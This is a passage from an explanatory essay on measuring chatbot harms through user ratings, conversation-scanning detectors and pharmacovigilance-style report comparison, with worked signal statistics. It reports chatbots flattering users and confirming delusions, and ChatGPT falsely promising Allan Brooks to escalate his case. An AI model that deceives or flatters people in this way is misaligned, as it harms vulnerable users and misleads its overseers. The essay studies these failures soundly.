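The team also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who had visibly adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above the baseline. Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments and the text suggested that this had gone against their own values. Many of these users expressed regret. A man who immediately regrets sending his ex-partner a message that Claude wrote knows that something went wrong and can give the conversation a low rating, but a man who has come to believe that his family is spying on him has no reason to do so, because he thinks Claude helped him see the truth.

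Some of this contrast comes from how the team identified the cases. They treated regret as one sign that an action had gone against a user's values, so low ratings are to be expected in those cases. Their signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. A user who adopted a false belief, saw through it a month later and never went back to the conversation would not appear in the data as dissatisfied.

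Ratings can also be skewed because people choose whether to give them. Suppose users are pleased with half of a group of conversations but are four times as likely to click when pleased as when displeased. Then 80% of the clicks will be thumbs-up. If people who confide in a chatbot are especially inclined to click when pleased, their conversations will look more popular than they are. A rating also covers the whole conversation up to the click, so a thumbs-up may be for forty useful messages and not for the one that fed a suspicion. And users didn't see what Claude might have said instead. Sharma and colleagues concede these last two points, but argue that if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, their ratings should have shown it.

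Timing may also explain part of the gap, but at most about four percentage points. Monthly thumbs-up rates rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the same period. Those conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, while the baseline covers the whole period.

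Anyone who followed only the average would have concluded that Claude was improving, while potentially harmful conversations were taking up a larger share of the sample. That share may have grown for a harmless reason. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to rate coding sessions, for instance, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. But the average would look the same if the share had grown because Claude was doing more harm.

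### A preference model put to the test

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one input to training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model gives high scores to the kinds of answers users seem to like. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers to the same prompt and the one the preference model scores highest is kept. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly, much as longer training would, but leaves the chatbot unchanged.

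Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers to some prompt are disempowering, meaning that they confirm a distorted belief, hand down a moral verdict or take a decision out of the user's hands. If the preference model always scored such answers highest, the chance of ending up with one from 32 attempts would be

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

If it always scored them lowest, the chance would be 0.1³², which is practically zero. If its scores were unrelated to the matter, the chance would stay at 10%.

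The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The team selected among these answers using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that preference training steadily pushes a chatbot towards whatever users enjoy. Anthropic's preference model did not favour such answers as strongly as users' thumbs ratings suggest. But it didn't filter them out either, so a chatbot that already gave them would probably keep giving them.

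The result is weaker evidence about severe harm because the definition of a disempowering answer was so broad. In one published example, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. The preference model scored the bossier reply 0.838 and the other −0.139. If these scores convert to probabilities in the usual way, a rater would choose the bossier reply about 73% of the time, and many people would see nothing wrong with that. The other three published examples also involve everyday advice, about a toddler's tantrum, a child's homework during a divorce and a roommate's late payments.

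A few of the 360 prompts were about persecution and grandiose delusions, but the main result is an average over all of them. A preference model could favour the wrong answer to those few without changing the average much. The model that graded the answers sometimes classified similar replies differently, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effects may be smaller than the ones they measured.

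### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three public datasets of comparisons that companies and academics use for training. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one. They also had a model judge whether each user's claim was correct, since agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy.

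| Difference, in percentage points | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | Users of a public website | Crowdworkers | Annotators in five countries |
| All comparisons | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for more validating answers was weak overall, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating. These findings are evidence against the idea that human feedback in general teaches chatbots to flatter.

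Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. They favoured validation most when the stakes were high or when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Crowdworkers and annotators in the other datasets did so much less. This fits the suspicion that users' own ratings are riskier than paid ones, although the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models compared.

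Experiments test this more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), which had 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality than replies that told them they were in the wrong. In the earlier preprint, participants' stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher for the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

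Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Compared with people who used a neutral chatbot, those who used a sycophantic one rated their conversations as more helpful and reported feeling better after each session. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and they spent no less time with other people. Still, the trial is experimental evidence that a chatbot can get higher ratings after each conversation while an outcome in people's lives gets worse.

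Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the last was the model's default behaviour. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate persona was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. About 400 people then either discussed policy with one of the personas or got its feedback on their emails. They found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the sycophantic personas any higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark.

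Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona in each study, so they could have missed a modest difference. If their result holds, a company gains little approval by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering but loses some by making it more candid. Ratings would then do more to preserve existing sycophancy than to increase it.

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it, but a thumbs button records only whether they liked the answer. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated a highly sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than a less sycophantic one, a very large gap.

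A few people become strongly attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but users protested angrily, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their attachment does not mean that GPT-4o had harmed them, but if it had harmed some of them, their ratings would be a poor way to detect it.

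### Cause, failure to remove or failure to notice

Rating-based training might cause severe harm, fail to remove harmful behaviour that has another source, or merely leave a company unaware of the harm. The evidence that it causes severe harm is the weakest of the three. Meta's test is good evidence that rewarding users' reactions changes a chatbot's tone, and OpenAI suspects that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Williams and colleagues produced targeted harm with simulated users. OpenAI and Meta both assigned real users to different models, which is the right design for measuring cause, but neither reported whether more people came to harm with one model than with another.

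Sycophancy also has sources that don't involve user ratings, so a company that stopped collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still have to deal with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against an automated judge instead of people. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. In a separate test on 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without any further training.

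There is better evidence that ratings fail to remove harmful behaviour. Anthropic's preference model left the rate of disempowering answers roughly unchanged, and people in Naveed and Fain's studies gave lower ratings to the persona that best resisted pressure. However, both results concern mild or everyday behaviour, and a company can add other rewards that penalise sycophancy. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it has not disappeared.

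The strongest case is that ratings fail to reveal harm, and it holds whatever caused the harmful behaviour. OpenAI released a model partly because the users who tried it liked it, and soon had to withdraw it. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave their conversations better ratings than average. Most of those conversations would have counted as successes by their thumbs ratings alone, and Sharma and colleagues could identify them only because Anthropic had kept the text and a model had read it.

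## The case for scanning conversations

A drug company doesn't see patients take its pills, and it learns of a bad reaction only if someone reports it. A chatbot company stores both sides of each conversation, along with the date and model version. It also has the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so it has the denominator needed to calculate how often harm occurs, which drug regulators lack. Supporters of scanning want companies to search these conversations for harm using detectors, which are automatic classifiers, often language models, that flag conversations of a given kind.

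Sometimes the warning signs appear only in the chat. Before her death, 29-year-old Sophie Rottenberg confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The people most likely to file a report did not know what she was telling the chatbot, but a detector could have flagged her messages the same day.

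Detectors can also catch a chatbot's part in a crisis. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month convincing Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reviewed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This suggests the tools could detect the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI was using them on Brooks's conversations at the time. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review.

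### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of crisis appear in live ChatGPT traffic, as a share of users or messages. To do this, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what these conversations look like and how it wants ChatGPT to answer, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. OpenAI also estimated how much less often ChatGPT's answers fell short of the guides after an update to GPT-5.

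| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in undesired answers, live traffic | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people, as the newsletter Platformer calculated, and each 0.15% figure is about 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group.

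Together, the figures for users and messages imply that if people with signs of psychosis or mania write as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages contains such a sign. Someone who read one of their messages at random would usually see nothing wrong.

The best argument for scanning conversations is that a company can find a problem, change the model and check whether the problem has shrunk. But OpenAI's claimed improvement of 65% to 80% depends on guides it used both to teach the model and to grade it, so a mistake in a guide could raise the model's score while making its answers worse. OpenAI also does not give the starting rate, so a 65% improvement could mean that bad answers fell from 20% of all answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

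Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers and found smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%. They compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, whereas the live-traffic figures compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the two sets of percentages needn't match. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for judging which users show signs of a crisis.

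OpenAI also doesn't publish its detector's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) or its recall (the share of real cases that it flags). It says it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall. With conditions this rare, false alarms could make up a large part of the count.

OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its guides and methods would change. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that measurements in live traffic pick up changes in how people use the chatbot, while tests before release use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. On the mental health test, one version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the October model but better than the August one. An improvement in one version can therefore partly disappear in the next, which is a reason to keep measuring.

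In October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters story, reports that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its reminders work, but many teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway. Finding out how many would require a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder.

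### Anthropic's four-stage analysis

Sharma and colleagues took their 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. As with the rated conversations, they looked for potential distortion of users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The analysis had four stages:

1. **Screening.** A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removes conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user has malicious aims.
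2. **Grading.** Claude Opus 4.5 grades each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. It also grades four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to Claude. If the potential for distortion is moderate or severe, it looks for signs that the distortion actually happened.
3. **Summaries.** Opus 4.5 describes the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
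4. **Clustering.** Software groups similar descriptions together, and a language model summarises each group.

If a woman tells Claude that a glitch on her phone proves her brother is spying on her, and Claude agrees, screening should keep the conversation and grading should mark it as severe. The third stage would describe what Claude and the woman did, and the fourth would group that description with others about surveillance and persecution. The researchers would read the group's summary, which contains illustrative phrases but no word-for-word quotations. They sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs into 132 groups, about 55 per group. The method comes from Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy.

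About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The team found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in about 720 (0.048%). That search also covered conversations with moderate potential, so the 720 are not simply a subset of the 1,140. Some users had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and the consequences included lost money, legal trouble and damage to health. The team also found actual distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations. They found none of value judgments, but warn that people may take years to recognise such distortion.

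The sample is so large that chance adds little error. The 95% confidence interval for actual distortion of beliefs runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. But this range does not account for mistakes by the models that sorted the conversations. Screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings and dropped the rest before grading. Opus 4.5 came within one grade of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one grade apart. If moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, grading even a small share of them as severe by mistake could inflate the severe count considerably.

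The team wanted the classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but the summaries showed that it also mistakenly flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. OpenAI counted people who might be ill, however well ChatGPT answered them. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not that person was ill. One person could account for several of those conversations.

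### Measuring risk instead of harm

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that a company cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. Their team at Microsoft instead counts chatbot statements that could plausibly lead to harm. They chose eight behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay to meet its emotional needs, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to always agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

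The detector scans only the chatbot's replies. This reduces the need to label users' most private messages and keeps attention on the part of the conversation the company controls. It also makes the definitions easier to apply, because people can usually tell from one reply whether a chatbot has claimed to miss the user, but not whether the user is becoming dependent on it.

To train the detector, the team used language models to hold conversations designed to provoke these behaviours, which produced 47,062 replies from several leading chatbots. A language model judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. One person checked 2,959 of these labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

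The detector has two stages. The first converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model uses them to estimate the probability of each behaviour. The team set the cut-offs low enough to catch at least 90% of the real cases in a development set. A large language model then checks only the replies that pass the first stage, and the system flags a reply only if this second check also finds the behaviour.

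| Detector | Precision | Recall | Share of judgments needing the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, with stricter cut-offs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0% |
| Large model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Both stages | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27% |

With both stages, about 14% of flags were false alarms and the system missed about 24% of real cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. The first stage saved much more work on WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with older ChatGPT models, because the behaviours are rarer there. Checking 10,066 replies for eight behaviours takes about 80,500 judgments, and the first stage cut the number the large model had to make by 97.1%, to about 2,300.

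This makes it much cheaper to check a whole service, but the detector's accuracy there is less clear. The precision and recall figures come from the artificial conversations. On real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, precision was about 76% for the six behaviours with enough examples. On WildChat, the two-stage system flagged 1.5% of replies, while the large model alone flagged 0.4%. The two-stage system should flag a reply only if the large model also flags it, so its rate should not be the higher one, and neither rate is a reliable guide to ordinary traffic.

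Ignoring the user's messages can make a harmful reply look harmless. If a user who has hinted at suicide asks about tall bridges, a reply that lists some looks like tourist information when read alone. The eight behaviours also leave out some of the most dangerous things a chatbot can do, such as encouraging suicide or confirming a user's belief that his family is plotting against him. Akpinar and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, and that they chose the behaviours partly because a detector could measure them from a single reply. They have not tested whether people who receive more replies with these behaviours come to more harm.

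A detector that reads both sides of a conversation can find distress more directly, but it may be much worse at finding a chatbot's bad responses to that distress. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested one on 100 fictional therapy conversations written by clinicians. It found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, including subtle ones, with no false alarms. But it caught only 74% of those in which the AI therapist had responded badly to such signs. The sample was small, and even the perfect result is compatible with a true recall of 84% for signs of self-harm.

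### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards, because someone who dies and someone who loses interest both stop writing. Sharma and colleagues could detect actual distortion only when users revealed it in the same conversation, so they think their figures are probably a lower bound.

Supporters of scanning can reply that a company doesn't always need to know the outcome before acting. If Claude tells a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him, Anthropic has reason to change Claude's behaviour whether or not he later confronts them. The argument works well for behaviour that is bad in almost any setting, but less well for affection or agreement, which may comfort one user and isolate another. In those cases, a company needs evidence about outcomes before it knows what to discourage.

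Companies can get some of that evidence by asking users directly. According to a New York Times investigation, researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. They found that the heaviest users fared worst. Such surveys can connect what people do with a chatbot to how they feel, but a study of 981 people is far too small to provide much evidence about a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

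Most large analyses also look at one conversation at a time. Sharma and colleagues did so because of privacy restrictions. Their method could miss a user who asks Claude one mildly worrying question every evening for three months, since no single conversation would get a high grade.

The Microsoft team applied their detector to 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. When a reply encouraged attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely to do so as an average reply. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. A company could therefore look for runs of flags instead of reacting to each one. Part of this clustering may arise only because some conversations are affectionate throughout and others never are. These were also single conversations, so the results do not show how a person changes from week to week.

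In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give ChatGPT relevant context from earlier conversations when a user may be at risk. The summaries weaken the objection that a company can judge only one conversation at a time. OpenAI says that mental health experts helped decide when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. According to the news site NeuronFeed, safe responses improved by 39% in the company's tests of suicide and self-harm scenarios that ran across several conversations, though the tests didn't measure what happens to users.

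### Slow reviewers and late alerts

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week, the work would take 100,000 hours. OpenAI would need 2,500 people working 40 hours a week, not counting false alarms or other kinds of crisis.

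Alerts to parents have had similar trouble. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, but no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that the link between two accounts can take hours to become active, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the organisation behind the tests, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The only accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations.

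These failures matter more when scanning is used to respond to emergencies than when it is used to measure harm. A company that wants to know whether its latest model feeds delusions can analyse last week's conversations this week and still correct the next version. It can have detectors read most of them and people check a sample. But a teenager who is planning to hurt herself tonight needs someone to respond within minutes.

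### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so their conversations are useful for finding harm but intrusive to read. A worker in the Pulitzer Center's account used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living". Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. The privacy risk therefore does not come from safety work alone.

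Users also worry about what a company will do with what it finds. In 2025 OpenAI said its reviewers might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. Many users were angry. Futurism quotes the objection that criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes, could no longer count on confidentiality. If scanning makes people in distress stop confiding in the chatbot, it could miss some of the people it is meant to find, and the measured prevalence of harm would fall without anyone being safer.

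The main reply is that measurement doesn't require employees to read individual conversations. Anthropic's researchers worked from summaries of groups, and Microsoft's detector needs only the chatbot's replies. Neither method removes the problem completely, because a language model still has to process the conversation, and a chatbot's reply often repeats what the user just confessed. Akpinar and colleagues also recommend encrypting the results, deleting them when they are no longer needed, and never using a flag to judge an individual user. That last rule protects people from false accusations but prevents a company from using the flags to find someone who needs help.

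OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, could reach a small team of human reviewers. This would keep most conversations private but make it harder to find out when a detector is wrong. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on artificial and public conversations instead of routinely reading private ones, and warn that the resulting probabilities may not hold for live traffic.

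On the Replika conversations, the large model flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies as claims to have a body. Most of those replies contained stage directions from role-play, which Akpinar and colleagues had left out of their artificial conversations. The large model may have correctly flagged a chatbot pretending to be human, or it may have misread role-play that both sides understood. The researchers say that people would have to label more of the conversations to find out.

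## The case for collecting reports and comparing them

A detector finds only the harms that someone has defined, in conversations that a company has kept and is willing to search. Reports can come from anyone, including a user who has recovered, a mother who read the chats on her son's phone, or a psychiatrist who admitted three patients with the same story. Supporters of monitoring chatbots the way drugs are monitored for side effects want a public body to collect these reports for every chatbot and compare them, so that it notices when one harm is reported unusually often for one product.

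Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, make the fullest case for collecting and comparing reports, drawing on reporting systems for medicines, aircraft and computer security. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose something similar for any AI system that the public deals with. Researchers who apply pharmacovigilance (drug safety monitoring) to algorithms use Embi's term, algorithmovigilance, and focus mostly on healthcare. The term now covers complaints and safety events as well as technical checks, according to *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*. Problems are easier to notice in a hospital, which knows what system it bought and has staff there when something goes wrong, than in private life, where nobody is watching a person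 talk to a chatbot alone at night.

### What reports can add

Suppose a man stops sleeping, loses his job and is admitted to a psychiatric ward. His chat log may show only that he talked a lot about physics and then stopped writing. His wife can report the date of the admission, the diagnosis and whether he had been ill before. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter (2026) asked colleagues for evidence of real harm from chatbots that people use for health advice, and the replies pointed only to incident reports, clinical trials and data from health providers.

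Reports can also reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, because a person filling in a form can describe anything. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA's databases let it watch for risks it has not specified in advance. In an example from Dai and colleagues, Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an analyst could have spotted the increase almost as it happened.

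This advantage over scanning is limited, because Anthropic's clustering tool, Clio, can also reveal unexpected patterns, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. But Clio starts with all conversations, most of them harmless, whereas reports come from people who think something went wrong.

An outside body can also collect reports without any company's permission and compare companies with one another, whereas OpenAI's detectors cover only ChatGPT. Public access to the reports lets outsiders check the regulator's work, and all 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed allow at least some access. In RADAR, a drug safety project, academics investigated cases themselves and found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine surveillance had missed. Some of their findings led to changes to the drugs' labels.

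Gailmard and colleagues would require AI developers to report a narrow set of very serious events and let everyone else report voluntarily. They would also shield companies that report promptly and honestly, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep quiet. They want the compulsory list to start narrow because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. A narrow list cannot include harms that nobody has thought of, so those would have to come from voluntary reports.

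Collecting reports achieves little unless someone compares them. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. As far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints taken together have never led to enforcement or legislation, although academics who analysed them found troubling patterns. VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, is used to identify events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. This has revealed several side effects.

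Without a formal reporting system, some problems still come to light on social media, but those that make good posts get more attention. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was funny and easy to show in a screenshot. Reddit threads from around the same time described relatives with spiritual delusions that had been building for weeks. Dai and colleagues suspect that those threads had less effect on OpenAI than the posts about flattery, partly because readers saw them as individual stories rather than as evidence of a pattern.

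### A worked comparison

The table below is invented. A regulator holds 5,000 reports about chatbots, of which 500 concern model A.

| | Delusion reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| All other models | 60 | 4,440 | 4,500 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Delusions make up 8% of the reports about model A (40 of 500) and 1.33% of the reports about the other models (60 of 4,500). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

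PRR = (40 / 500) / (60 / 4,500) = 6.0

Chance affects these counts, so the ratio needs an interval. Analysts calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equally far from no effect. The standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/40 − 1/500 + 1/60 − 1/4,500) ≈ 0.199

Dividing and multiplying 6.0 by e^(1.96 × 0.199), which is about 1.48, gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.9. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two small counts, 40 and 60, so another 10,000 reports about bugs and billing would hardly narrow the interval.

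The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds that a report about model A concerns a delusion are 40 to 460, and for the other models they are 60 to 4,440:

ROR = (40 × 4,440) / (460 × 60) ≈ 6.4

Its standard error on the log scale is √(1/40 + 1/460 + 1/60 + 1/4,440), or about 0.210, so the interval runs from 4.3 to 9.7. The two measures are close when the event is a small share of all reports.

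Tan and colleagues define the PRR the other way round, dividing model A's share of the delusion reports by its share of all the other reports, which would give 4.3 here. The ROR is the same either way.

A third approach asks how many delusion reports model A should have. It accounts for a tenth of all reports, so if delusions had nothing to do with the choice of model, it would account for a tenth of the 100 delusion reports:

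expected count = 500 × 100 / 5,000 = 10

The regulator has 40, four times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because model A's own 40 cases are part of the 100 used to calculate the expected count. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count over the expected count, after adding half a report to each:

IC = log₂((40 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.5)) ≈ 1.9

An IC of 0 means no association, and each extra point means twice as many reports as expected. Its lower 95% limit follows a formula that *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* applies to cancer drugs, where O is the observed count:

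lower limit = IC − 3.3 / √(O + 0.5) − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

For model A the lower limit is about 1.4.

| Measure | Model A | Common threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 6.0 (4.1 to 8.9) | At least 2, with a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 6.4 (4.3 to 9.7) | Lower limit above 1 and at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.9 (lower limit 1.4) | Lower limit above 0 |

These are the thresholds in *A real-world data analysis of tirzepatide*, a study of a diabetes and weight-loss drug. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts in the table are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 102. EMA, the European regulator, has used a simpler rule for the PRR that requires a lower limit above 1 and at least three reports. Model A passes all these tests.

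The thresholds are conventions, and no threshold finds all the real problems without false alarms. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) tested the IC on 69 drugs that the FDA had approved in 2015 and 2016, using reports from the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The IC flagged about half of the side effects that the FDA later added to the drugs' labels. The paper's figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the pairings of a drug and a suspected side effect that never reached a label, though some of those may be real side effects too.

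That record is good enough to be useful alongside other evidence. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* describes a study in which the European regulator concluded that statistical screening worked best when combined with trials, periodic safety reviews and other routine monitoring.

### Two or three reports

Severe harms are rare, so the first evidence of one may be two or three reports. Suppose a new model has only ten reports, two of them about delusions. Since 2% of all reports in the database concern delusions, the expected count is 0.2, and the new model has ten times that. This ratio is higher than model A's, but it would fall by half if one of the two reports turned out to be misfiled.

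The PRR handles this badly. Its interval for the new model runs from about 2.9 to 36, which is wide but well above 1. The interval formula is an approximation that works poorly with such small counts, which is one reason to require at least three reports.

The IC deals with the problem through Bayesian shrinkage. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior assumption and updates it with data. Here, the assumption is that the model and the harm are unrelated. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts has the effect of adding a little evidence for that assumption, as if half a report had been observed where half was expected. This pulls the ratio noticeably towards 1 when there are only two real reports, but hardly affects it when there are 40.

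| Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | IC | Lower limit of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Two reports don't produce a signal, but three put the model just over the threshold. A single report of an extremely rare event has a raw ratio of 100, which shrinkage reduces to 2.9.

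Shrinkage prevents many false alarms from coincidences, but it causes some delay. If two families describe children who died after the same unusual sequence of messages, it would be foolish to wait for a third report just because the lower limit is −0.8. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method, says that analysts should combine the statistics with a careful reading of individual cases. Two such reports would justify that reading immediately.

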